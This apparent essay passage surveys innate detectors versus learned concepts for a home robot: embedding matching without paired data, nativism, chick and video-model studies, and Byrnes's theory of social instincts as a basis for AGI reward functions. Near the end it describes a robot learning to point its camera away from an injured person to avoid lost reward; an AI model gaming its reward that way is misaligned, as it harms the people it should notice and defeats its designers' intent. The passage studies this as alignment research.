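Finally, the network only detects a concept and doesn't act on it. Pickett and colleagues suggest attaching a reward to the detector, so that a robot would learn to bring about whatever activates it. One of them, Joseph Modayil, had earlier worked with Sutton on robots in which a learned prediction triggered a fixed response, and a fnord detector could trigger one too. But if the designer doesn't know the robot's motors either, building in a response such as "back away" is as hard as building in a detector for unknown sensors. Milano and Nolfi found that embeddings of instructions learned through action resembled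 those of language models, so relations between actions could perhaps serve as a prior too. Their agent had an easier task, though, because it chose among six ready-made moves, such as "turn left" and "drop", and imitated demonstrations that used the same six.

### Matching trained networks without examples

A trained language model contains relations among far more concepts than anyone could put in a table. Pickett and colleagues suggest using one in place of their letter pairs, although their loss would need changes because language models take definite words as input rather than probabilities. Other researchers have used the relations inside trained networks more directly, by trying to align the embeddings from two networks without any known matches between them.

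*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for pairs of text models. The researchers gave their program, vec2vec, embeddings of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another. It learned to translate between them under several constraints. A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones, translating an embedding there and back should return the original, and embeddings that were close together should stay close. In a test on one pair of models, translation failed when the researchers dropped either of the last two constraints.

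With all the constraints in place, they tested 20 translations between five text models. The nearest of 8,192 candidates to a translated embedding was the correct one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the models. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, the figure ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The CLIP embeddings were also of text, so the experiment did not connect pictures with words.

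Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues also had to keep the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) presents a more stable method that requires less computation. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters and measures how similar that model's clusters are to one another. It then searches for the pairing of clusters that makes the two models' sets of similarities agree best, restarting 30 times. It computes a rotation from this rough pairing and then refines the rotation. The pairing step resembles solving the toy language, but it uses similarity between clusters instead of the order of letters.

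Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to words. For each of ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures, and they did the same with a language model's embeddings of the class names. The method chooses, from about 3.6 million possible pairings of the classes with the names, the one in which the distances between classes are most like the distances between their names. The best vision model got 80 per cent of the classes right on one set of pictures and all of them on another. Guessing would get 10 per cent.

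The best pairing can be hard to find. In one comparison, two common search methods got stuck on clearly worse pairings and got only 34 and 38 per cent of the classes right, while methods that found the best pairing got them all right. The fnord encoders got stuck in much the same way.

These results used more human knowledge than the title suggests, because people had already sorted the pictures into classes. When a clustering program did the sorting, the best accuracy was 51 per cent. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected classes on which the vision and language models already agreed, which requires knowing the correct pairs. They also point out that concepts such as "freedom of speech" may have no counterpart in images.

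### Coarse matches and how to check them

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, used individual photographs and captions instead of sorted classes. They split a captioned collection so that the training data never included both a photograph and its caption. Their method, GeoWarP, begins with clusters, as Dar's does, then alternates between guessing which photographs and captions match and computing the best rotation for those guesses. When they ranked all the captions by how well they fitted each photograph, an average of 15.4 per cent ranked above the correct one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, gives 0.06 per cent.

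The method therefore gets the kind of scene and the broad category of object right more often than the details. It worked best when the two models arranged their embeddings in similar ways, but measuring that similarity requires matching pairs, so someone without pairs could run the method but could not reliably tell whether it had worked.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced both problems by using several models at once. They ran seven vision models on the same photographs and three text models on the same captions. They didn't know which photographs went with which captions, but they knew which seven embeddings came from the same photograph. This let them combine the vision models into one arrangement and the text models into another, and then match the two. When they matched each pair of models separately, 14.6 per cent of captions ranked above the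 correct one. Combined matching reduced this to 1 per cent. The figure exceeded 5 per cent in 68 of 105 cases with separate matching and in none with combined matching.

One way to check a match without known pairs is to compare it with matches from other models. Independent matches that connect the same photographs and captions are more likely to be right. In tests on ordinary photographs, this check ranked a successful match above a failed one about 97 per cent of the time.

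The combined method did no better than chance on radiology scans with their reports and on molecules with their descriptions. Matches made with the correct pairs were much better, but they scored lower than the wrong matches on the method's own measure of fit. A longer search would therefore only have found a wrong answer with a higher score. The comparison between models did reveal the failure.

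### A text model inside the robot

The manufacturer could use this kind of matching to choose an address for a concept before the robot has learned it. It would install a frozen text model, compute the embedding of "something heavy is about to fall", and connect that point to a circuit that makes the robot back away. Once the robot had learned to see through whatever camera its body came with, a matching program would rotate its visual embeddings to align with the text embeddings. A scene whose embedding was close enough to the chosen point would then trigger the circuit.

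At present the match would probably be too coarse. The method mostly recovers scenes and broad categories, and a pot half over the edge of a shelf differs only in a detail from the same pot pushed safely back, so the robot might back away from every kitchen shelf. The robot would also need varied experience. Yin and colleagues made new matches on three collections of 8,000 to 20,000 photographs, and two of the matches failed. A match made earlier on a larger collection still worked on those photographs. Adding a new vision model to that earlier match took about a second of computing, provided the new model had processed the same pictures as the old ones. A robot with a new camera could do something similar if it kept the old camera for a while and pointed both at the same scenes.

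Even a few known pairs help a lot. With up to 20 of them, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. A built-in detector could supply such pairs if the manufacturer knew at least one of the robot's sensors, such as a force sensor in the base. Whenever the sensor registered a heavy jolt, the robot could pair the camera's view from a few seconds earlier with the text about something heavy being about to fall. However, the GeoWarP experiments used correctly matched photographs and captions, while some of the robot's pairs would be wrong because other events, such as a person jumping off a chair, would also jolt the sensor.

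## How much has to be built in

The network that learned to recognise "fnord" started with a table of English letter pairs, while the home robot's looming detector contains only a little geometry. A manufacturer could build in far more than either, such as the laws of motion or a catalogue of heavy kitchenware. It could also leave out the detector and let the robot learn which growing images end in a collision. Researchers have argued for decades about how much has to be built in, for animals as well as machines, and they often mean different things by "innate".

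### Knowledge, learning machinery and signals

An agent may start with knowledge of the world, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. It may start with learning machinery, meaning its network's wiring and the rules that adjust the connections. It may also start with signals that mark some events as important, such as a reward for food or a penalty for a crash.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, distinguish innate content from innate learning machinery, and they count the learner's objectives as machinery. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone separates training signals from architectures and learning rules. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should drive learning. The separation is useful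 here because the objective "predict the next video frame" would suit almost any agent with a camera, while "avoid hard blows" suits only an agent that blows can damage.

A looming detector can belong to more than one category. Its formula contains a little knowledge of the world, and its output also serves as a signal if it triggers a retreat or trains a predictor.

Most people in the debate accept some built-in machinery and signals, and disagree mainly about built-in knowledge. Even nativists, who think much of the human mind is innate, think people learn a lot. Laurence and Margolis say people may have innate concepts or systems for subjects such as danger, predators and tools, but they expect many of the systems to be specialised for learning. A system for food, for example, might help someone learn what to eat. The robot's high-energy detector, together with the predictor it trains,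 would be a small system of this kind for danger.

### The case for building in more

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need some 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

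Many animals behave competently soon after birth, when they have had almost no time to learn. Zador concluded from this that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring, which also prepares animals to learn quickly. The genome can't store most of what an adult knows, but on his view it specifies this wiring through compact rules. He also argued that the long training of an artificial network is more like evolution than like anything an animal does in its lifetime.

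A narrow detector fits easily through this "genomic bottleneck". The locust formula has two adjustable numbers, α and δ, although the genome also has to encode how to grow the neurons that compute it. A catalogue of dangerous objects would take up far more space and soon be out of date.

In 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaZero, a program famous for teaching itself chess and Go, relied on a search procedure that its programmers had built in. He also proposed ten things that an intelligent machine might need from the start, including ways to represent objects, causes and paths through space. Several of these are closer to machinery than to knowledge, since a system that can represent causes would still have to learn that heavy pots cause dents.

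The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of *core knowledge* comes closer to innate knowledge in the strict sense. It holds that humans have ancient, specialised systems, innate or early to develop, for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents. Much of the evidence comes from babies, who look longer at events that seem physically impossible, such as a hidden object vanishing. But babies a few months old have already watched many objects, so their surprise alone doesn't show that the knowledge is innate.

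### The case for building in less

Richard Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers had built their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs, and simpler general methods had repeatedly overtaken those programs once enough computing power and data became available. Sutton argued against building in knowledge, but the reinforcement learners he has spent his career on still need a learning algorithm and a reward.

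Sutton's lesson applies best where experience is plentiful. Aw and colleagues argue that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that built-in structure is the right choice when data are limited, as they are for a child. They add that a search or learning process, possibly evolution, can find this structure, so it need not conflict with the lesson. The home robot is in both situations, because it has hours of video every day from which to learn what shelves and pots look like, but may see a heavy pot fall only once a month. General methods may therefore work well for recognising objects but badly for learning which ones to avoid.

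In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, Sloman and Chappell look to animals to consider how much to build into a robot. *Precocial* young are competent soon after birth, like deer that run with the herd within hours. *Altricial* young, including human babies, start out helpless but can end up with much more impressive skills. Sloman and Chappell think every species has its own mixture of ready-made and learned skills, and that robots may need a similar variety.

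They suggest that a ready-made skill is better when an animal has no opportunity to learn, like a young blackcap that migrates alone for the first time. The same applies when a mistake may be fatal, as when a young salmon fails to recognise a predator, or when learning would take too long, as it would for a wildebeest calf that has to keep up with the herd. Learning is better when the surroundings are unpredictable or contain things the species has never met. For machines, they recommend ready-made skills for flight control and learned ones for robots that care for elderly people.

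A home robot needs both built-in detectors and learned concepts. A falling pot could wreck the robot before it had learned anything, which is a reason to build in a response to looming objects. But no manufacturer can list everything a family will put on a shelf, so the robot has to learn about many objects in the home.

Innate structure can also restrict what an animal learns from a signal. Sloman and Chappell cite a 1972 experiment in which rats readily learned to connect the taste of water with sickness and a ringing bell with an electric shock, but could not learn to connect noise with sickness or taste with shock. A manufacturer could limit the robot's crash predictor in the same way, by giving it access to camera images but not to background music.

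Sloman and Chappell doubt that rewards and punishments drive all learning. They conjecture that some altricial animals, including humans, constantly experiment for no immediate benefit, store what they discover in reusable pieces, and later combine the pieces to solve new problems. If they are right, the robot might learn most of what it needs to know about balance by pushing harmless objects around. A crash detector would then have to connect to a concept the robot had already learned through play.

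### Animals raised without faces

Since infants start learning at birth, some researchers test innate knowledge by controlling what young animals see. Arcaro and Livingstone raised monkeys for a year without letting them see faces. The monkeys' missing face patches never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys, even after the monkeys began to see faces. They may have needed to see faces at a particular age, or a year without faces may have been hard to make up for.

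Other monkeys seem to have had an innate preference for faces. According to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred to look at them, both human and monkey. After researchers let them see only one kind, their preference shifted towards that kind. This result is hard to reconcile with Arcaro and Livingstone's monkeys, which preferred to look at hands. A crude detector outside the cortex might direct a young monkey's gaze towards faces, and its influence might fade if the monkey sees no faces for long enough. Differences between macaque species could also explain the conflicting results.

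Newly hatched chicks give clearer evidence of a detector because they can hatch in the dark and see and walk well soon afterward. Lorenzi and Vallortigara report in *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* that such chicks prefer a stuffed hen to the same hen cut up and scrambled, but not to a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. They seem to respond to the arrangement of head and neck that all three animals share. Chicks also approach moving points of light that trace a walking hen or cat. This innate structure roughly guides where a chick looks and what it approaches, but the chick has to learn which animal is its mother.

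Evolution can also provide a specialised ability to learn something without providing the knowledge itself. One species of paper wasp, whose members have varied faces, seems to have a special ability to learn faces. A closely related species without distinctive faces lacks this ability. Honeybees can learn to tell faces from other patterns, but only after specific training.

An artificial network can learn to recognise faces without a built-in face detector. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, removed every image that contained a face from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network showed no significant loss in recognising faces as a category or in telling them apart. Some of its units still responded selectively to faces, although less exclusively than usual.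 What it had learned from other objects evidently carried over to faces. But nothing in AlexNet makes it look at a face or treat one differently from any other object. A face detector in a newborn animal may matter more for directing its attention than for supplying the features it uses to tell faces apart.

### Chicks against transformers

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compares chicks with *vision transformers*, networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. These networks have no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together, and they are reputed to need enormous amounts of data.

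The chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. It rotated through 60 degrees, so each chick saw only part of it. In the second week, the object appeared on one wall from new angles and an unfamiliar object appeared on the opposite wall. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object in all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

The researchers then built the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a chick moving around inside would have seen. They collected 80,000 small images for each of four rearing conditions, at ten per second, or a little over two hours of viewing per condition. The network had no labels during this stage. It learned to give similar representations to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other, since views that close in time usually show the same thing.

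Most of the transformers then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks had. Networks with a built-in preference for local patterns did better, scoring 7.3 per cent above the main transformer and 19.6 per cent above another kind. This built-in preference apparently helped but was not essential. Pandey and colleagues also question whether chicks learn from little data. If a chick's brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second while the chick is awake, it receives about 430,000 images on the first day.

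The comparison between the chicks and the networks is less equal for their responses. To test the networks, the researchers froze them and trained a final layer on 11,000 images labelled with the object's identity. The chicks got no labels and showed that they recognised the object by staying near it, because they had imprinted on it. The network also scored significantly above chance in a version of the test without labels, so it had learned to separate the objects by itself. But no version of the test explains why a chick would walk towards one of them. The labelled layer replaces the link between object and response that imprinting creates in the chick, which requires a built-in signal.

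Some of the structure an animal has at birth may come from learning before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) describes transformers trained only on simulated prenatal visual experience. Their early layers came to respond to edges and their later layers to shapes, much as in a newborn's visual system. This weakens the inference that structure present at birth is specified by the genome. The distinction matters less for the robot, because its factory training already counts as built in.

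### Learning physics from video

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the theory of core knowledge on a network called V-JEPA. Researchers train V-JEPA by hiding parts of ordinary videos and having it predict its own learned representation of the hidden parts instead of their exact pixels. They do not program in the idea that objects exist.

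The test copied the experiments with babies. The network watched pairs of videos that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. The researchers measured how far its predictions were from what happened next, and counted a pair as correct if this error was larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA scored 98, 66 and 62 per cent on three collections of videos, where guessing would score 50. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70 per cent on every property tested in the easiest collection. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

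The results are mixed for a robot that has to avoid falling pots. On one set of tests, the network scored 98 per cent at judging whether objects had proper support, compared with 58 per cent for networks with random weights. But it scored close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that an agent may have to handle objects to learn about them.

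Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, then used a harder collection, IntPhys2, which has moving cameras, shadows and more natural obstacles. They trained a version of V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. They also tested existing networks, including the one Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours.

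| Training video | Correct on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|
| Three children's head cameras, 472 hours | 50% |
| Same head-camera collection, but a network that predicts pixels | 53% |
| Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| Very large mixture, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |
| Human participants | 96% |

Neither the child's point of view nor thousands of times more video made much difference. The network with tutorial training had done well on the easier collection, but those scores probably overstated how much physics it had learned. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) similarly warns that a benchmark score alone doesn't fully distinguish a grasp of physics from a general sensitivity to how images change over time. Su and colleagues suggest adding data on the agent's own actions and movements, for example from an accelerometer. The home robot's force sensors could provide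 similar data.

A perfect score on these tests would not give the robot a sense of danger. A network scores well by being surprised at impossible events, but a pot falling off a shelf obeys physics. The better the robot understands gravity, the less the fall should surprise it. A floating pot would surprise it much more, even though it would be harmless.

### Asking a learned model what would happen

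Aw and colleagues also trained networks on children's head-camera video and got much better results on a different kind of test. Their network receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame up to 450 milliseconds later, and fills in the rest of the later frame. The complete frame shows what things look like, so the few extra patches mainly add information about how things have moved.

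The researchers then extract knowledge from the network with small fixed programs. To find the outline of a cup, for example, a program shifts one patch of the cup and checks which other parts of the predicted image move with it. The network learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children. It judged which of two points was further away with over 90 per cent accuracy. It was also tested on what happens when a hand moves an object, sometimes with one object resting on another, and came close to 100 per cent on most of these tests. A version that learned from 132 hours of a single child's video did about as well on most tasks.

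The tests were fairly easy to pass. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and the program showed the network where the hand would end up. The main benchmark didn't test hidden objects or weight, so its results don't contradict those of Su and colleagues, whose networks had to follow hidden objects over longer periods.

The learning machinery mattered, since the network performed substantially worse on the same video when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the architecture, the learning algorithm and the programs that query the network are innate, while the content is learned. They suggest that evolution may have hard-wired circuits that do the same job as their programs, and that such circuits would be compact enough to fit through Zador's bottleneck.

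This offers another way to avoid Turner's problem. The programs change an input image and compare the output images. The format of both is known in advance, so the programs don't need to find where the network stores its concept of an object. A fixed detector could work the same way. The robot could use its network to predict what would happen if the pot moved slightly, then run its ordinary looming detector on the predicted images. If the predicted pot grew larger as it neared the camera, the robot could back away before the real one moved.

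Aw and colleagues have not tried this, and their network could not yet do it well. It predicts less than half a second ahead, and its images blur when several outcomes are possible. To cover a whole fall, the robot would have to chain several predictions, and the errors would probably grow at each step. The manufacturer would also have to decide which pots to run predictions for and which way to push them.

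### Learning to detect a collision

It may be possible to train the looming detector rather than specify it with a formula. Zhou, Li and colleagues built some of the known anatomy of the fruit fly's visual system into small networks, then trained them to tell simulated objects on a collision course from others (*Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons*, 2022). They used no recordings from neurons during training, yet some of the networks came to respond much like the fly's own looming neurons. Thieu and colleagues later compared a network of this kind with infants' blinks.

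Training also produced a second, opposite arrangement of connections that the fly does not have. Large enough networks of either kind detected collisions accurately. The task and the anatomy therefore make a detector like the fly's more likely but do not guarantee it. A manufacturer that trains its detector would need to check which arrangement it has, since two networks with the same score may fail in different situations.

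The experiment shows that a network can learn to detect looming, but it needed examples that someone had labeled as collisions. Labeling is easy in a simulation, because the programmer knows where every object is going. An animal without a teacher would have to learn from being hit. A robot could get its labels from contact sensors, as Verschure's simulated robot did when it learned to steer away from obstacles. Collecting enough examples this way would be slow, though. Thieu and colleagues used 1,315 clips of ordinary video for their classifier. If the robot needed as many, half of them collisions, and bumped into something twice a day, collecting them would take about 11 months.

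In Sloman and Chappell's terms, risk and time are both reasons to use a ready-made detector here. The manufacturer can still train it in simulation at the factory, using the designer's labels, so the robot never has to be hit. Starting from a video model, which must already track growing images in some form, might also reduce the number of bumps needed, but none of the studies above tested that.

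### Innate signals as teachers

Marblestone's essay starts from Byrnes's division of the brain into a *Learning Subsystem*, which learns from scratch, and a *Steering Subsystem*, whose logic the genome specifies. On this account, the Steering Subsystem contains reflexes and also sends signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns. Marblestone calls this the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in contrast to Sutton's "bitter lesson".

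The two lessons are more compatible than their names suggest. Marblestone accepts powerful general learning in the cortex and puts most of the species-specific detail into the signals that train it. Survival and reproduction would be useless as training signals because death comes too late for an animal to learn from it, so evolution had to supply rewards for intermediate steps. He suggests that beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, and that human brains give special attention to faces and voices. The Steering Subsystem needs its own senses to compute such signals before the cortex has learned anything. In mammals, he assigns this role to the superior colliculus, which quickly detects simple cues for motion, faces and threats.

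Some evidence is consistent with brains having many specialised teaching signals built in. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Specialised signals would need many different parts, whereas a general learner could consist of similar parts repeated many times. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and much else, so the count doesn't show how many of the cell types are involved in teaching. Fruit flies offer more direct evidence, as they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to separate compartments of their centre for associative learning.

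Marblestone acknowledges that many details of the theory are still hypotheses and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects. In the theory, the signals can depend partly on learning. A young songbird, for example, memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. The responses of some of its dopamine neurons depend on whether a note is closer to the memorised song than previous attempts or further from it, so the bird corrects itself by a standard it has learned. When it sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, and it performs the song as it has learned it so far.

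This goes beyond the mover experiments because the songbird uses something it has learned to guide further learning. A robot could do the same by using bumps to learn about looming, and then looming to learn about shelves. But even the songbird needs an innate drive to copy older birds, or it would have no reason to treat their song as a standard. The robot's video contains no such starting point. For a network that predicts images, a pot that smashes the robot's arm and a curtain that moves in a draught are both just changes to predict. The manufacturer has to supply the signal that marks one as worse.

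## From detecting danger to caring about people

The home robot's manufacturer can mark a smashed arm as bad because the robot's force sensors register the blow. Crashes vary, but they all deliver energy, which a sensor can measure. If the pot lands on the owner's foot instead of the arm, the arm's sensors register nothing, and no single pattern of light or sound marks pain in another person. The owner may scream, turn pale and silent, or laugh because a child is watching. She may also scream at the mess without being hurt. Grief is even harder to detect, since people often learn of a friend's loss from a text message.

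A crude detector can at least register that a person is there. Byrnes argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (last revised May 2026) that this may be enough to start from, because the brain can work out the rest using what it has learned about its own feelings.

### A flag for other people

Nearly all animals treat members of their own species, or *conspecifics*, differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or raise young. Byrnes infers that they have innate detectors for conspecifics. In people, these would respond to things like faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. He hypothesizes that any of these detectors can switch on the same signal in the Steering Subsystem, a "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A short-term predictor learns to anticipate the flag, so the flag also comes on when you merely think of a friend who is abroad.

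The 2026 version renames the flag the "social attention reflex", which better describes what it does. It turns your eyes and thoughts towards the other person, much as the orienting reflex turns them towards a spider. For a fraction of a second, it also turns your attention away from the state of your own body.

### Using one's own feelings to read someone else's

That brief lapse matters because of how the brain labels its own feelings. A person's learned world model includes concepts of inner states, such as tension and pleasure, but these are as unlabelled as the rest of its contents. The fixed circuits have direct access only to the bodily states. Byrnes proposes a short-term predictor that takes the learned concepts as its context and the actual bodily state as its label. It learns that the concept of tension goes with being tense, which gives the fixed circuits a signal that shows when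 the concept is active. An engineer who searches a trained network for the direction that represents "about to fall" does much the same thing.

Just as the spider predictor learns only while you attend to what you see, this predictor learns only while you attend to your own body. When you are absorbed in a novel whose hero is in a rage, the concept of rage is active, but you may feel only mild anger, or none. Learning from such moments would weaken the link between the concept and the signal, so the predictor stops learning during them but still produces output.

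Now suppose that Zoe, a character in Byrnes's examples, walks in smiling. The flag comes on and your attention leaves your own body, so your concepts of feelings no longer have to match how you feel. Instead, they come to fit the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe. You have learned from your own life to associate pleasure with smiling, and the association works in both directions, so her smile weakly activates the concept of pleasure. The predictor then sends a pleasure signal to the fixed circuits, which treat the pleasure as Zoe's because the flag is on.

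Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*, but he warns that the name may overstate what happens. Your world model only has to link Zoe with the concept of her feeling; you don't have to take her perspective or share the feeling. The mechanism also works only for feelings. If you work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the fixed circuits can't use that information, because the genome contains nothing about saxophones.

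The brain also has to distinguish Zoe's feelings from your feelings about her. In the earlier version of the work, Zoe is a tyrannical boss. One predictor, which uses visual signals, learns to raise your heart rate when she approaches. A second, which uses concepts of feelings, does not respond to that pattern but does respond if Zoe herself seems stressed.

### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

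Detecting that Zoe is in pain doesn't yet give you a reason to help her. Byrnes adds an innate parameter that ranges from enemy to friend. If it is positive, her apparent pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, which produces compassion. If it is negative, the signs flip and her displeasure becomes rewarding, which produces spite. Your own momentary arousal at noticing her scales the result up or down, since it reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit and gives no formula, but a simple version would be

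reward = importance × friendship × apparent feeling,

where importance runs from 0 to 1 and the other two run from −1 to 1. Suppose your neighbour and your boss are equally upset, at −0.5, and you feel equally friendly towards both, at 0.8. If the neighbour's importance is 0.2 and the boss's is 0.9, the rewards are −0.08 and −0.36. An equally important enemy, at −0.8, would give you a reward of +0.36 for being just as upset.

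Other instincts would set the friendship value. Byrnes suggests that it depends partly on whether thinking about someone already feels good, perhaps because they fed you when you were hungry.

The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. Eye contact and a tap on the shoulder set off the person detectors strongly, and both usually happen when the other person is thinking about you. If Zoe looks pleased at that moment, she is probably pleased with you. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

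| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire you | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |

One of his readers pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting the soldier's side to lose. A single number for friendship can't easily represent that, unless it changes from moment to moment.

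### How much of this is established

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his argument. He considers the general problem, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rates, and about reading other people's feelings from one's own concepts. He describes the compassion and spite circuit as much more speculative and oversimplified at best. In an earlier post, *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, he thought he might have "a foot in the door". He now calls that post wrong, and uses "a foot in the door" again to describe the current hypothesis.

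Nobody has found the circuit in a brain. Byrnes guesses that the flag is one of many small cell groups in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating the brainstem's face detector and then studying each area it sends signals to. He also cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they seemed friendly towards. This fits his account, but he concedes that it also fits a simpler one, in which rats find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats make an effort to harm rats they hate.

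The hypothesis predicts that someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will care more about being admired than about other people's welfare. Byrnes therefore expects people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to lean towards seeking status. He hasn't checked this, and says other factors could obscure it.

The mechanism is unconfirmed, and the work remains a preprint. He offers it as a plausible explanation that experiments could test. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he had said he only wanted to indicate the kinds of algorithms researchers should look for. The mechanism could be useful to an engineer even if the brain works differently, but the evidence from humans that it leads to kindness would then no longer apply.

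### Cannell's more direct route

Cannell proposed proxy matching in a reply to Turner, which also contains a shorter account of empathy. People's innate circuits display their emotions through facial expressions, tone of voice, pupil size and blink rate. Other people's innate circuits can detect these signs, which then serve as proxies for learned models of what others feel. The brain can then use the learned models in planning, for example to predict how a friend would take bad news.

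The detectors in Cannell's account already carry information about the emotion, whereas Byrnes's indicate only that a person is present. But the two accounts overlap, because Cannell also suggests that the brain's own emotional circuits could act as a proxy while it simulates someone else.

Byrnes has argued against a version of the direct route that a reader put to him. He doubts that innate responses to facial expressions are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is less of a problem for Cannell, since blind people can hear tone of voice. Byrnes also doubts that very brief expressions trigger strong innate reactions. If they did, he argues, people would learn to notice them, as they quickly notice a foul smell or a ball flying at their face. That argument doesn't apply to an ordinary smile or sob, which people notice easily.

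The two routes would lead a robot to make different mistakes. A detector for crying also fires at actors and at people chopping onions, and training on it could build those cases into the learned concept, as boots can become part of a gosling's concept of its mother. A robot that uses its own states to understand people might assume that they want what it wants, for example that its tired owner would like to sit near a wall socket. *Social drives 1* describes how people sometimes make the same mistake, putting others in situations that they themselves would enjoy.

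Cannell also proposes a crude measure of whom to care about, based on how much brain capacity a person devotes to modelling someone. Evolution needed some approximation of kinship, and this measure would provide one because we model our families in the most detail. By itself, it would also make people fond of an enemy they had studied for years, so Cannell adds a correction in which the brain estimates how altruistic the other person is and adjusts its sympathy accordingly.

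### What an artificial agent would need

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks how to use these ideas in "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system that is as capable as people and learns by algorithms similar to the brain's. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have also called for building concern for people into AI systems. Byrnes imagines that a team has built a brain-like AGI, but it pursues its reward without caring about anybody, so the team asks him what reward function to write instead. He wants to borrow Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward from people and leave out the two kinds of reward that concern enemies. His plan has three ingredients.

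The system first needs concepts of human emotions that a fixed circuit can read. It could have human-like emotions of its own and label them with the kind of predictor described above. The home robot would struggle with this, because none of its internal sensors measures anything like grief. Alternatively, the system could watch a lot of video and form concepts that help it predict how people behave, and engineers could then find and label the ones for emotions. Byrnes leans towards this option. He doubts that engineers could write the concepts by hand, because most of the work lies in connecting each emotion to the sights, sounds and situations that go with it.

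The second ingredient is a way to make the system use those concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Trained classifiers can already detect faces and speech, so they could replace the brainstem's detectors. They would then have to direct the system's attention, as the flag does in Byrnes's account of the brain. Byrnes would also reward the system for paying attention to people.

These detectors influence whom the system cares about. If they are too narrow, it may be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria, and if they are too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. As a real example of overly broad concern, Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the language model LaMDA. Byrnes's instinct is to tune the detectors to people only and rely on people's wish to see animals treated well. But the detectors determine only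 where concern begins, and it can change later. People argue about whether flies or bees have feelings, for example, and some change their minds after reading a blog post.

The third ingredient is experience in which the system's thoughts about people trigger the rewards. Video could teach sympathy but not the wish for approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the system. Learning to want approval would require conversations with real people, who could thank the system for a good answer. Developers could use a classifier to choose whose approval counts.

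The reward has to respond to what the system believes as well as to what it currently perceives. A robot that lost reward only while an injured person was on camera would learn to point the camera elsewhere. *Social drives 1* argues that a predictor has to feed into the reward, so that merely knowing about someone's suffering is unpleasant too.

### The incentive to look away

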